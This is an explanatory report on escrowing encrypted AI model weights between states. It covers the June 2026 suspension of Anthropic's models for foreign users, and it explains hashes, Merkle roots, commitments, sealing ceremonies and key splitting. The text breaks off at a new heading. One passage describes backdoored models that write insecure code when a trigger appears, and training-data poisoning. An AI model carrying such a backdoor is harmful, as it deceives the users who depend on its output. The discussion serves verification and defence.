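# Verifying that escrowed encrypted AI model weights are genuine and usable

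## What an escrowed model promises and what its beneficiaries cannot see

In model weight escrow, the developer of an advanced AI model, or the developer's home state, deposits an encrypted copy of the model with third parties. Another state may open the copy only if an agreed event occurs, which would usually be the loss of ordinary access to the model. The idea resembles software escrow, in which a supplier leaves its source code with an agent, who passes it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. There is no public record of a working weight escrow between states, so this outline is an inference from software escrow, cryptography and a few similar proposals.

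A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, at great expense, until the model gives useful outputs. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file, the software to load it and enough suitable chips can run the model indefinitely without asking the developer. Such files are large but portable. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At two bytes per weight, a common format, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

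Moonshot publishes its model weights, but the leading American developers mostly keep theirs and sell access to models running on their own computers. Foreign users therefore depend on the developer and on the government with authority over it. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), which argues for cooperation among mid-sized economies, lists service restrictions and the selective withholding of frontier capabilities among the ways leading AI states could harm states that rely on them. Publishing the weights would remove that dependence, but publication cannot be undone, and a developer worried about theft or misuse will not publish. Escrow is an attempt to give users some of the security of owning a copy without giving them the copy yet.

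### How the deposit would work

A depositor places a model in escrow for a beneficiary, the state that may one day use it. They first agree on the model and on the release condition. The depositor then encrypts the weights, using a secret number called the key to turn the readable file (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). Anyone who has the key can reverse the process. The depositor splits the key into shares so that, say, any five of seven can rebuild it. Custodians, who might be neutral states, an international body or commercial vaults, hold the shares and store the ciphertext. If the agreed event occurs, they give their shares to the beneficiary, who rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and runs the model on its own chips. The depositor keeps its own plaintext throughout and goes on selling access to the model.

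Without the key, a securely encrypted file looks like random bytes and reveals little beyond its length. This protects the depositor, but it also means the beneficiary cannot distinguish five terabytes of encrypted frontier model weights from five terabytes of encrypted noise.

### The suspension of June 2026

A case that lasted less than three weeks gives the idea its urgency. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the company received a US government directive to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement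 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government said it was worried about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the method's importance, but users abroad had no part in that dispute. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, without any contractual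 remedy. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO were among the European bodies that had only just gained access to Mythos.

Access returned in stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing wider access to Mythos 5 for international partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future releases. His letter appears in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*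 notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

An escrow would have preserved a foreign government's access to the model during those nineteen days only under fairly demanding conditions. This is an inference, since nobody is on record as having had an escrow. The depositor would have had to seal the model before release or in the three days after it. Enough key shares would already have had to be outside American reach, because an order against access by any foreign national would presumably also forbid giving a foreign government the key. The release condition would also have had to cover such a short interruption, since a clause with a thirty-day waiting period would never have triggered. Because access returned only partially on 26 June, a condition that refers to "restored access" also needs to specify whose access.

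The service that returned on 1 July also differed from the earlier one. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and when it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. So a product name does not specify exactly what a beneficiary is owed. In an escrow, "the deployed model" has to mean the model that the developer serves to its own users at a stated time.

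### Six claims that need checking

A beneficiary can rely on a deposit only if six claims about it are true. Any of them can be false, through fraud or by accident. The examples are inferences from ordinary engineering practice because there are no real deposits to draw on.

The deposited model has to match the deployed one. A depositor who wants to withhold its best model could seal a smaller one and pad the file to the right size. An honest depositor could pick the wrong file, because a training run produces many saved versions of the weights, and their names may differ by a digit. The agreement itself can also be ambiguous about which version is owed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model but differ in safeguards. Anthropic builds some safeguards into the model by training it to decline dangerous requests, and runs others as separate systems around it. An agreement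 that promises only "the model" doesn't specify whether the beneficiary gets a version that declines those requests.

The escrowed model must be complete, because every answer passes through its layers in turn and losing a small part can ruin the whole model. A fraudulent depositor therefore has little reason to fake the entire file when it could overwrite one stretch with random bytes and leave the rest genuine. A failed transfer or a decaying disk in the vault can accidentally do the same damage.

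The key shares must open the ciphertext. A depositor can easily cheat by handing out shares of some other key, which all seven custodians then guard faithfully for years. Honest custodians can also lose shares, through failed hardware or staff who leave without telling anyone the passphrase, until fewer remain than the threshold requires.

The model also has to run, which requires software that loads the weights, a tokenizer (the table that converts text into the numbers a model takes as input) and suitable chips. The depositor might leave out one of these, or supply a version that makes the model's answers worse without causing an obvious error. The depositor might also, by accident, prepare the model for chips that the beneficiary can no longer buy when the weights are released.

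The model must also contain no planted defect. The main fraud risk is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A model with a backdoor could write sound code for years, then write insecure code when the trigger appears. A depositor may also unknowingly pass on a defect that someone else planted. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who poison public code repositories with material that may end up in the training data of new models. Careless compression before sealing is a more ordinary cause of defects, and could worsen performance in, say, one language that nobody tested.

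Finally, the copy has to be recent enough to be useful. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces the next version, so a copy sealed in June is already two versions behind. A depositor can avoid replacing an old copy by describing each new model as a minor update that the agreement does not cover, or both sides may forget to schedule a renewal.

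Most of these failures come to light on the day of release, when relations between the two sides are presumably at their worst and the depositor has the least reason to help. By then it is also hard to tell fraud from accident, because deliberate and accidental file corruption can look alike, and a depositor who cheated can blame bad luck. These are strong reasons to check the weights before release.

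### Why decrypting and looking defeats the escrow

Decrypting the deposit to test the model, even briefly, gives the tester the plaintext weights. The tester could copy them and seal the deposit again, and the original would show no sign of the copying. If the beneficiary runs the test, it receives the model whether or not the release condition has been met, and the escrow becomes the transfer that the depositor was unwilling to make.

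If a custodian decrypts the weights to check them, it holds something that every capable intelligence service would like to steal, and the beneficiary learns only what the custodian chooses to report. If the depositor instead decrypts them on its own premises while the beneficiary's experts watch, the experts see only a screen connected to the depositor's computers, which could be running any model.

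Physical deposits are easier to inspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a plan for international AI institutions, compares part of its scheme for a jointly trained model to President Eisenhower's suggestion of an international "nuclear bank" that would hold fissile material. An inspector can weigh and assay uranium in a vault without taking any. With model weights, the information is the asset, so an inspector who sees all of it acquires the asset.

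Opening the escrow fully and testing the model once would still leave doubts. Someone would have to show that the file returned to the vault was the one that passed the test, and reading through trillions of weights would not reveal a backdoor.

### Establishing facts about a file without reading it

Cryptographers have ways of proving things about data that stay hidden, and three of them matter most for a deposit.

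A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of a single bit gives an unrelated one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash. The hash thus serves as a fingerprint. A beneficiary that received the hash of the weights at the time of sealing could tell after decryption whether it had the same file. (A Merkle tree arranges many hashes so that one value covers every piece of a file and anyone can check a single piece alone.)

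A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing them. It works like a note sealed in an envelope and left in plain view. The writer can no longer change the note, a property cryptographers call binding, and nobody else can read it yet, which they call hiding. One simple commitment is the hash of the data together with a long random number. The committer publishes the hash and later reveals the data and the number, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare. Without the random number, an outsider could hash guesses until one matched, which is a real danger for short messages but not for a file of several terabytes.

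A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the prover could show that a particular ciphertext contains the file matching a particular commitment, without revealing the file or the key. To do this, the prover answers random challenges that it would have only a negligible chance of answering correctly if the statement were false.

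These tools can prove that the ciphertext contains the committed file, but not that the file is a working model. Someone could commit to random noise, encrypt it, and produce a valid proof that the ciphertext contains it. Something outside the cryptography has to connect the committed file with the model that people actually use.

### Proposals for guaranteed access

Most writing on guaranteed access concerns promises, which give beneficiaries no deposit to inspect. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) is the broadest treatment. It defines benefit sharing as deliberate efforts to spread AI's economic and wider social benefits to more countries, and sooner. It identifies three routes, which are sharing development resources such as computing power and data, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money AI generates. The paper says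 access can come through applications, programming interfaces or open-source models. A provider can switch off the first two but cannot take back the third, so escrow would fall in between. The paper also warns that powerful states could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones. A working deposit should reduce that threat somewhat, though a depositor who controls the renewals would regain some of that leverage.

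Four months before the June directive, Chavez (2026) observed in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that Washington was offering partners "sovereign AI" built on American technology without guaranteeing uninterrupted access to the most advanced resources. He suggested clearer terms on non-disruption and suspension, and practical rights of exit. In May 2026, Leicht's *Cut Off* proposed a harder bargain, in which allied governments offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for contractual guarantees of frontier access. A company that broke the agreement would lose the power supply to its expensive data centre. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft has pledged to go to court if a government orders it to suspend its European operations.

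The June episode weakens the case for all of these. The order came from the government, not from Anthropic, the company whose contract would have been at stake, and Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same day. Leicht expects companies that have invested in foreign data centres to lobby against such orders. Lobbying might work over months, but neither it nor a lawsuit would have worked by the evening of 12 June. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after the event, still include negotiated access guarantees in their strategy for dependent states, but only as one layer alongside open-weight models and pooled regional capability. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, so that members have guaranteed access to models of their own.

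Encrypted weights appear in a smaller group of proposals. The closest to an escrow is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress about a joint effort to build artificial general intelligence. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to its founding members, and two-thirds of them would have to consent to decryption. The draft treaty names nine founders, so six would have to agree. This is meant to guard against defection by the United States, for instance by seizing the data centres once the project has succeeded. The passage doesn't describe how a member such as Canada could check that its part belongs to the real model.

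Other proposals use the same mechanisms to restrict the use and spread of models, although *Domestic frontier AI regulation* mentions that states in a joint project may want the trained weights themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body decides who gets a decryption key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers encrypting weights so that only chosen chips can decrypt and run them, and cautions that an attacker with physical access could probably extract a chip's private key unless the makers had hardened it substantially. The accompanying checks serve the same restrictive purpose, such as monitoring public releases for models released without permission or establishing everywhere a model is run.

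Those checks would catch a model running where it should not, but would miss a deposit that fails to run where it should. Under a locking regime, the developer hopes to use the model itself one day, so it wants the locked file to be sound and nobody else needs to test it. A depositor in an access escrow, however, has its own copy and loses nothing directly if the sealed one is unusable.

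## Fingerprinting the weights with hashes and Merkle trees

A hash is the check on a deposit that takes the least computing. It commits the depositor, before anyone needs the model, to the exact bytes it must provide. Computing the hash takes less than an hour and produces a 32-byte string, short enough to print in the escrow agreement. The hash cannot show that the model is any good, but most of the stronger checks start from it.

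### From a weight file to a single hash

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 1 terabyte (TB). The two sides first have to agree on how to store the weights in a file. A large model consists of many tables of numbers, called tensors, which can be stored in any order. The agreement therefore specifies a canonical form, which sets the order of the tensors (for example, alphabetical by name), the number format, and the order of the bytes within each number. Two engineers who start from the same model and follow these rules will get identical files.

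The depositor cuts the file into 1,000,000 shards of 1 megabyte (MB) each, numbered from 0 to 999,999. With a single hash of the whole file, anyone who wanted to check one part would need the entire file.

Before hashing each shard, the depositor puts a salt in front of it, a secret random string of, say, 32 bytes that is different for every shard. Without salts, an outsider could test a candidate shard against the hash, even though the 500,000 weights in a shard are too many to guess. Someone who was offered a stolen copy could hash one shard to find out whether the copy was real. Unsalted hashes would also reveal any layers the developer had left unchanged from a published model. The salt makes each hash a commitment that hides its shard. The depositor has to seal the salts, which total 32 MB, along with the weights, because without them the beneficiary could decrypt the model but not recompute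 the fingerprint.

The depositor then combines the hashes in pairs. A well-documented recipe comes from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining strings end to end, and with the salts added, it looks like this:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ shard)

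node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The first line gives a million leaf hashes. The second combines them in pairs into 500,000 nodes, then 250,000, and so on. After 20 rounds one hash remains, the Merkle root, because 20 doublings cover up to 1,048,576 leaves. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaf hashes from node hashes. Without them, a cheater could join two hashes from the middle of the tree and present the result as original data.

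With SHA-256, each hash is 32 bytes, so the tree takes about 64 MB. The depositor keeps the tree and publishes only the root. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a contractor has trained a model honestly, does much the same with saved versions of a model. It cuts a canonical version of the file into numbered chunks, includes each chunk's number in its hash, and puts only the root on a blockchain.

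### Checking one shard

Suppose an inspector wants to check whether shard 700,000 belongs to the committed file. The depositor sends the shard, its salt, and a 640-byte membership proof made up of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each.

1. The inspector hashes the salt and the shard to get the leaf.
2. The first hash in the proof is the leaf of the neighbouring shard, 700,001. Hashing the two leaves together gives a node that covers both shards.
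3. The second hash in the proof covers shards 700,002 and 700,003. Combining it with the previous result gives a node that covers four shards.
4. The inspector carries on up the tree. After nineteen combinations it has the node over the last 475,712 shards, and the twentieth hash in the proof covers the first 524,288.
5. Combining those two gives a root, which the inspector compares with the published one.

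If the roots match, the shard is the one the depositor committed to, and it sits at position 700,000. The shard's number determines whether each hash from the proof goes on the left or the right, so a shard from elsewhere in the file would fail. To pass off a different shard, the depositor would have to break SHA-256 by finding two inputs with the same hash. (Because a million is not a power of two, the tree is slightly lopsided, and the last 16,960 shards need fewer than 20 hashes.)

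Proofs grow very slowly with the size of the file. Kimi K3, at 5.6 TB, would need 23 hashes instead of 20.

This check also reveals a megabyte of the weights to the inspector. Checking every shard this way would reveal the whole model, so the inspector can check only a few, picked at random after the depositor has published the root.

### One root for the weights and another for the ciphertext

The root described so far is computed from the plaintext. The beneficiary needs this root most on the day of release, when it decrypts the file, rebuilds the tree and compares the new root with the one it received years earlier. Until then, the plaintext root gives no information about what is in the vault.

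The depositor builds a second tree over the ciphertext so that the beneficiary can check what the custodian is storing. These shards need no salt because secure encryption already makes them look random, so the custodian can show them to anybody. At any time, the beneficiary can ask the custodian for a particular ciphertext shard, such as number 700,000, and its 640-byte proof. A correct answer shows that the custodian still has that shard exactly as the depositor sealed it. If the agreement allows the beneficiary a copy of the whole ciphertext, the beneficiary can also recompute the root. These checks can catch a decaying disk, a failed transfer or a swap inside the vault.

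Even with both roots, a depositor could cheat by building the plaintext tree over its real frontier model and the ciphertext tree over a terabyte of encrypted noise. Any plaintext shard that the depositor opened from its own copy would match the plaintext root, and every ciphertext shard in the vault would match the ciphertext root. No calculation on the roots alone could expose the switch, because neither encryption nor hashing leaves a visible relation between input and output, so the beneficiary would discover it only after release.

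Someone with the key could detect the switch by decrypting ciphertext shard 700,000 and checking the result against the plaintext root. This works if the depositor encrypts each shard separately and keeps the numbering. An escrow agreement should require both, since doing so adds almost no overhead. Without the key, evidence linking the two roots has to come from witnesses to the sealing, a sample of decrypted shards, or a cryptographic proof. Some such proofs replace the Merkle root with a polynomial commitment, which is easier to do algebra on.

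### Signing the roots and logging them

The depositor puts both roots, the canonical rules and the model's name into a short statement. It then adds a digital signature, which only it can produce and anyone can check, so that it cannot later disown the roots. Finally, it enters the signed statement in a public log to show that the statement existed by that time.

Certificate Transparency is the obvious model for this, and Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism could log any kind of binary data. Whoever submits an entry gets a signed timestamp. The log is a Merkle tree that can only grow, and its operator can prove that an old version of the log is contained in the new one. For a log with a billion entries, that proof takes at most 31 hashes. If the operator issues a timestamp but leaves out the entry, it can't produce a membership proof for that entry, which is evidence of misconduct.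 If Anthropic had logged a root for Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the company could later have proved that it didn't make the root up after the directive of 12 June.

The operator can still cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues concede this and say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft published in July 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, offers a partial fix. Other parties verify that the log is operating correctly, add their own signatures, and may keep full copies. In an escrow, the beneficiary and the custodians could easily do this themselves, though that is an inference.

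AI developers already have tools for much of this. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a stable version of its model-signing software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) says the software can sign models of any format and size and works with several types of key. Google (2025), which launched it with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, says its purpose is to let users verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers created. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it. As of May 2026 the newest version was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released on 10 October 2025, and the package listing still classed it as alpha, an early stage of development.

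The recommended way to use it relies on Sigstore, a free signing service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer's training system obtains a certificate that is tied to the developer's identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log called Rekor, so a company can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. Rekor uses the same kind of Merkle tree as Certificate Transparency, according to code documentation on docs.rs. The signature covers a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of every model file's path and hash.

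These tools accept any format, so a depositor could presumably use them to sign a ciphertext today. They are less suited to the plaintext, because the manifest has only one unsalted hash per file and an inspector would need the whole file to check a single megabyte. The tools are also meant to show users who made a model they already have. An escrow beneficiary doesn't have the model and already knows who made it.

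### Why the same model can have a different hash

A hash depends on bytes, and the same model can be stored as many different bytes. For example, the weight 0.1 is 3DCD in hexadecimal when stored in bfloat16, a two-byte format common in AI training, but 2E66 in the older half-precision format, which also uses two bytes. The two stored values differ by about a tenth of a percent, and a model converted from one format to the other will usually behave almost identically. But the conversion changes nearly every shard, and therefore the root.

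Developers often go further and quantise a model, rounding each weight to one byte or less so that the model costs less to run. A developer might train in one format, serve a quantised version to most customers, and seal the original. The sealed file would then not match the one in service, even though the developer had done nothing dishonest.

Cutting the file up differently also changes the root, even if every weight stays the same. Shards of 2 MB would give 500,000 leaves and an unrelated root. In the OpenSSF scheme, splitting a model into 100 files instead of 50, or just renaming one, changes the manifest. Fresh salts change the root too, so two beneficiaries who received deposits of the same model could not tell that the models match by comparing roots. The depositor can avoid this by using the same set of salts in every deposit of a given model version.

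Matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are the same, but a mismatch proves only that they differ somewhere, possibly by one harmless bit. A dishonest depositor could therefore blame quantisation if the Merkle root of the sealed file differs from that of the deployed model. The agreement should name one master format and require the depositor to publish the exact procedure for converting it into each version it serves. Anyone who later had the master file could then run the conversion and compare hashes. This only works if the procedure gives the same result every time. Some quantisation methods round at random or adjust to sample data, so the depositor would also have to fix the random numbers and the sample.

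### What a matching root leaves open

Like any commitment, a Merkle root is just as valid over noise, so someone has to tie it to a model that works.

Research papers often assume this step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check that a provider ran a particular model on a user's request. The protocol allows for the possibility that the provider falsified its record of the computation, but assumes that the commitment to the weights is correct. This is reasonable if a trusted party made the commitment, but in an escrow it comes from the depositor, whose honesty is in question.

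*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to its model and then runs a secure multi-party computation with a regulator, where each side contributes secret data without showing it to the other. The regulator verifies that the model meets some requirement, such as fairness, and that the commitment is to that model, then signs the commitment. Users who trust the regulator can rely on the signature. In a similar arrangement for escrow, a beneficiary's own agency would sign the plaintext root after testing the model behind it. However, the joint computation would probably be far too slow for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) mentions the simpler option of opening the commitment to the regulator, but in an escrow that would hand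 over the weights.

A root also cannot show which model is answering users, because the developer can publish the root of one file and load another onto its servers. Sharif's draft proposal for signing AI model outputs notes that Sigstore covers files at rest, not what the models produce. Tests can compare the sealed copy with the live service, and special hardware could check the weights as they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, that hashes the running weights and code so that an inspector can confirm that the model in service is the one that passed an evaluation. In 2025 the paper estimated that this was one to four years away and said it was uncertain whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. It adds that the same approach could work without such hardware but would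 be easier to fake.

### A proposal to give every deployed model an identity hash

Audrey Tang's *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), a short post from 28 August, combines most of these pieces. Tang is Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador and was its first Minister of Digital Affairs. SpaceXAI had asked Tang to help publish the "For You" recommendation engine of the social network X. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had promised in July to publish all of X's code and let outside reviewers check that the running system matched it. Tang worried that publishing the weights could help fraudsters and still would not establish which system X had released.

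Tang sees the same problem in frontier models. Developers publish safety tests of a new model, but outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that the record of the tests is complete. Tang says operating system makers now publish hashes of their components so that users can tell whether two copies are the same. AI models have no equivalent, and a developer can change a model without changing its name.

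Under the proposal, the developer first publishes an identity hash for each snapshot it deploys, as part of the model's name. It then runs the safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, which permanently records the full transcripts and the hashes of the inputs. Finally, it escrows a copy with the same hash as the deployed system, for release on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models surpass it on every risk that developers track. After the release, anyone can check the hash and replay the tests. Tang adds that, before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

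The second step is the closest to existing practice. The day before Tang's post, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations of a Gemini model inside a protected computing environment that hides the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from Google. Tang also wants a complete transcript that nobody can edit.

Tang's escrow opens when the model has become fairly harmless, so that the public can audit old claims. An access escrow serves a different purpose, because a beneficiary that has lost access needs the model while it is still valuable. The identity hash would help both. An escrow agreement could specify by hash which model the depositor owes, which removes the doubt about what "the model" means, and the beneficiary could compare that hash with the deposit's plaintext root. The two would match only if the developer used the same canonical form, shard size and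 salts for both.

The weak point is that the developer computes the identity hash itself. Tang proposes deterministic inference, in which the same input always gives the same output. Anyone with the weights could then repeat an old request and see whether the answer matched. Models in service often aren't deterministic, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers, and that order can change with the number of other requests they are handling. Developers can fix the order, but this usually slows the model down. Even then, nobody outside the company could run the comparison until the escrow opened.

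The developer would also have to decide what the hash covers. If Anthropic did not change the weights of Fable 5 when it added the new safety classifier, a hash of those weights would have been the same before and after the suspension, even though the service users received had changed.

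## Sealing the weights before witnesses and guarding them afterwards

The plaintext root and the ciphertext root could still come from different data. One way to rule this out is to have the beneficiary and the custodians watch as a machine they trust reads the weights, hashes them, encrypts them and hashes the result.

The ceremony described here is inferred from other key ceremonies, arms inspections and encrypted file formats. The witnesses are engineers from the beneficiary and the custodians. They may see hashes, serial numbers and the equipment, but never the weights.

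### From the serving cluster to a checked machine

The ceremony starts at the serving cluster, the machines that answer users' requests. A copy from there is more likely to be genuine than a file from an archive, because the developer has a commercial reason to give paying customers the real model. The witnesses pick a server at random from those in service and watch an engineer copy its weights to a disk. They can see the hardware, but not which file is being copied. A depositor that controls the building could program its storage to send a weaker model whenever someone asks for a copy. Developers also tend to spread a large model over many chips, often in quantised form, so the engineer may have to fetch the master file from elsewhere. The witnesses then have only the depositor's word that this file matches the model on the servers.

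The disk goes to a sealing machine, which neither side wants the other to supply. The depositor fears that a machine from the beneficiary hides a transmitter or a spare memory chip. The beneficiary fears that a machine from the depositor will display the root of one file while encrypting another. Arms inspectors partly solve this problem with random selection. The two sides buy, say, ten identical computers from an ordinary dealer, and the witnesses choose one at random for the ceremony and take the other nine away to dismantle. A depositor that tampered with one computer would have a one in ten chance that it is used. If it tampered with all ten, the witnesses would have to miss the change in all nine they dismantle. The computer that handled the weights never leaves the depositor's building.

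Both sides also need to know what the machine is running. They can publish the sealing program's source code, compile it separately into identical files, and compare the hash with the copy on the machine before starting. (Chips that sign a statement about the code they are running could strengthen this check.)

The machine now computes the plaintext root, and the witnesses write down the 64 characters on its screen. Because the machine reads the file once to hash it and again to encrypt it, a doctored disk could supply the real weights the first time and noise the second. The program should therefore hash every shard again as it encrypts it, and stop if the new root differs from the first.

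### A separate key for every shard

Next the machine generates a master key, a random 32-byte number. Nobody can tell by looking at a number whether it is random, so a beneficiary or custodian who had tampered with the machine could rig the number and learn the key to the whole deposit. The depositor would gain little from doing this because it already has the weights. To guard against rigging, each party adds its own random characters, from dice if it likes, and the machine hashes them together with its own random number. The resulting key is unpredictable if at least one contribution was random and stayed secret.

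The machine derives a different key for each shard from the master key:

k_i = HMAC(K, "shard" ‖ i)

K is the master key, i is the shard's number, and HMAC is a hash computed with a secret key. Someone who learns the key to shard 700,000 can decrypt that shard but cannot compute K or any other shard's key. If one key covered the whole file, an inspector who was given it to check a single megabyte could decrypt the entire terabyte. Deriving the keys also saves storage, because the 32 bytes of K are enough to regenerate all million of them.

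Witnesses to the encryption see little more than a progress bar, so a depositor with a doctored machine could encrypt every shard under an unrelated random key and keep a list of the keys. If an inspector later checked a shard, the depositor could supply the right key and the shard would decrypt, but the custodians' master key would open nothing. To prevent this, the custodians can derive the inspector's key from their own shares of the master key, or the depositor can supply a cryptographic proof.

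The choice of cipher also matters, because some ciphers could let the depositor show the inspector one version of the weights and leave the beneficiary another. AES-GCM, probably the most common, attaches a tag to each ciphertext so that the key holder can detect tampering. But someone who chooses the keys can build one ciphertext that passes this check under two different keys and decrypts to something different under each. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues used this weakness in 2018 to defeat Facebook's system for reporting abusive attachments. Publishing a hash of every shard key at sealing would prevent the substitution.

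The machine then computes the ciphertext root. This is the only step the witnesses can repeat entirely on their own equipment, because they can safely take the ciphertext away. If the depositor swapped the disk on the way to the vault, the first person to rehash it would detect the swap.

### Splitting the key and closing the record

The usual way to split a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, is to make the key the value of a random curve at zero and give each custodian a different point on the curve. If recovering the key should take five custodians, the curve is a polynomial of degree four, so any five points determine it, while four leave every possible key equally likely.

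The witnesses see seven smart cards come out of the machine, but the depositor could have written shares of a different key on them. So before anyone leaves, five custodians put their cards back in. The machine rebuilds the key, decrypts some shards in memory and checks them against the plaintext root without displaying them. It can try all 21 combinations of five cards from the seven in a few minutes. This test catches faulty cards and honest mistakes, but not a doctored machine, which could report success regardless of the result.

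Destroying the working copies mainly protects the depositor. The sealing machine has held both the plaintext and the master key, so its drives are shredded rather than erased, since erasing a solid-state drive can leave data in spare memory cells. The witnesses can watch the shredding, but they can't rule out that the depositor kept a copy of the key. However, the depositor has the weights anyway, and the ciphertext root prevents it from using the key to prepare a different deposit. A retained key is mostly a danger to the depositor, since a thief who found it could open every copy in the vaults.

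Finally, everyone signs a record of both roots, the program's hash, the serial numbers, the people present and anything that went wrong. Each party takes a copy so nobody can edit the record later.

### CryptoTensors as a container for the deposit

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that already does part of this. It extends Safetensors, one of the most popular formats for published weights. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position, and the numbers come after it. CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor separately, with its own random key instead of a derived one. The header stores these keys, encrypted with the master key, and a digital signature protects the header against changes.

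The team tested the format on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, repeating each benchmark 20 times. These are three of them, saved with PyTorch and loaded with vLLM, a popular program for running models:

| Model size | Saving, plain | Saving, encrypted | Loading, plain | Loading, encrypted | Added to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1 s | 3.4 s | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 76 KB |
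| 8 billion | 24.2 s | 37.7 s | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 99 KB |
| 32 billion | 76.9 s | 150.4 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 178 KB |

Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about 62% for saving, which fits the four smaller models, but saving the two largest with PyTorch took nearly twice as long. They report that loading in vLLM took about eight times as long on average, though their timings imply a range of 6 to 20 times. Neither slowdown matters much for a deposit that someone seals once and loads perhaps once. After loading, the models generated text within about 3% of their normal speed.

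Encryption accounts for little of the extra time. For one tensor of about 300 MB, it took 0.046 of the additional 0.213 seconds, and copying data in memory took most of the rest. At that rate, encrypting a terabyte would take about two and a half minutes, while a hard disk that writes 250 MB a second would need 67 minutes to store it.

The format would need changes before it suited an escrow. Tensors are awkwardly large units for inspection. The 32-billion-parameter model has only 707 of them, averaging over 90 MB each, so opening one reveals far more than opening a 1 MB shard would. Giving each 1 MB shard its own entry would add about 250 MB to a one-terabyte file, or 0.025%.

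The readable header reveals the model's architecture, which a depositor may want to keep secret. It tells the beneficiary very little, since a depositor can attach a frontier model's header to random data. The header can also contain the web addresses from which the loading software fetches its keys, and rules about where the model may run. A beneficiary should read both before accepting the deposit, because an address on the developer's server, or a rule that restricts the model to the developer's machines, could make the file useless on the day of release. Zhu and colleagues designed the format to stop an outsider from using a stolen file, and they assume whoever supplies the keys is trustworthy.

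### Witnesses at the internet's root key ceremonies

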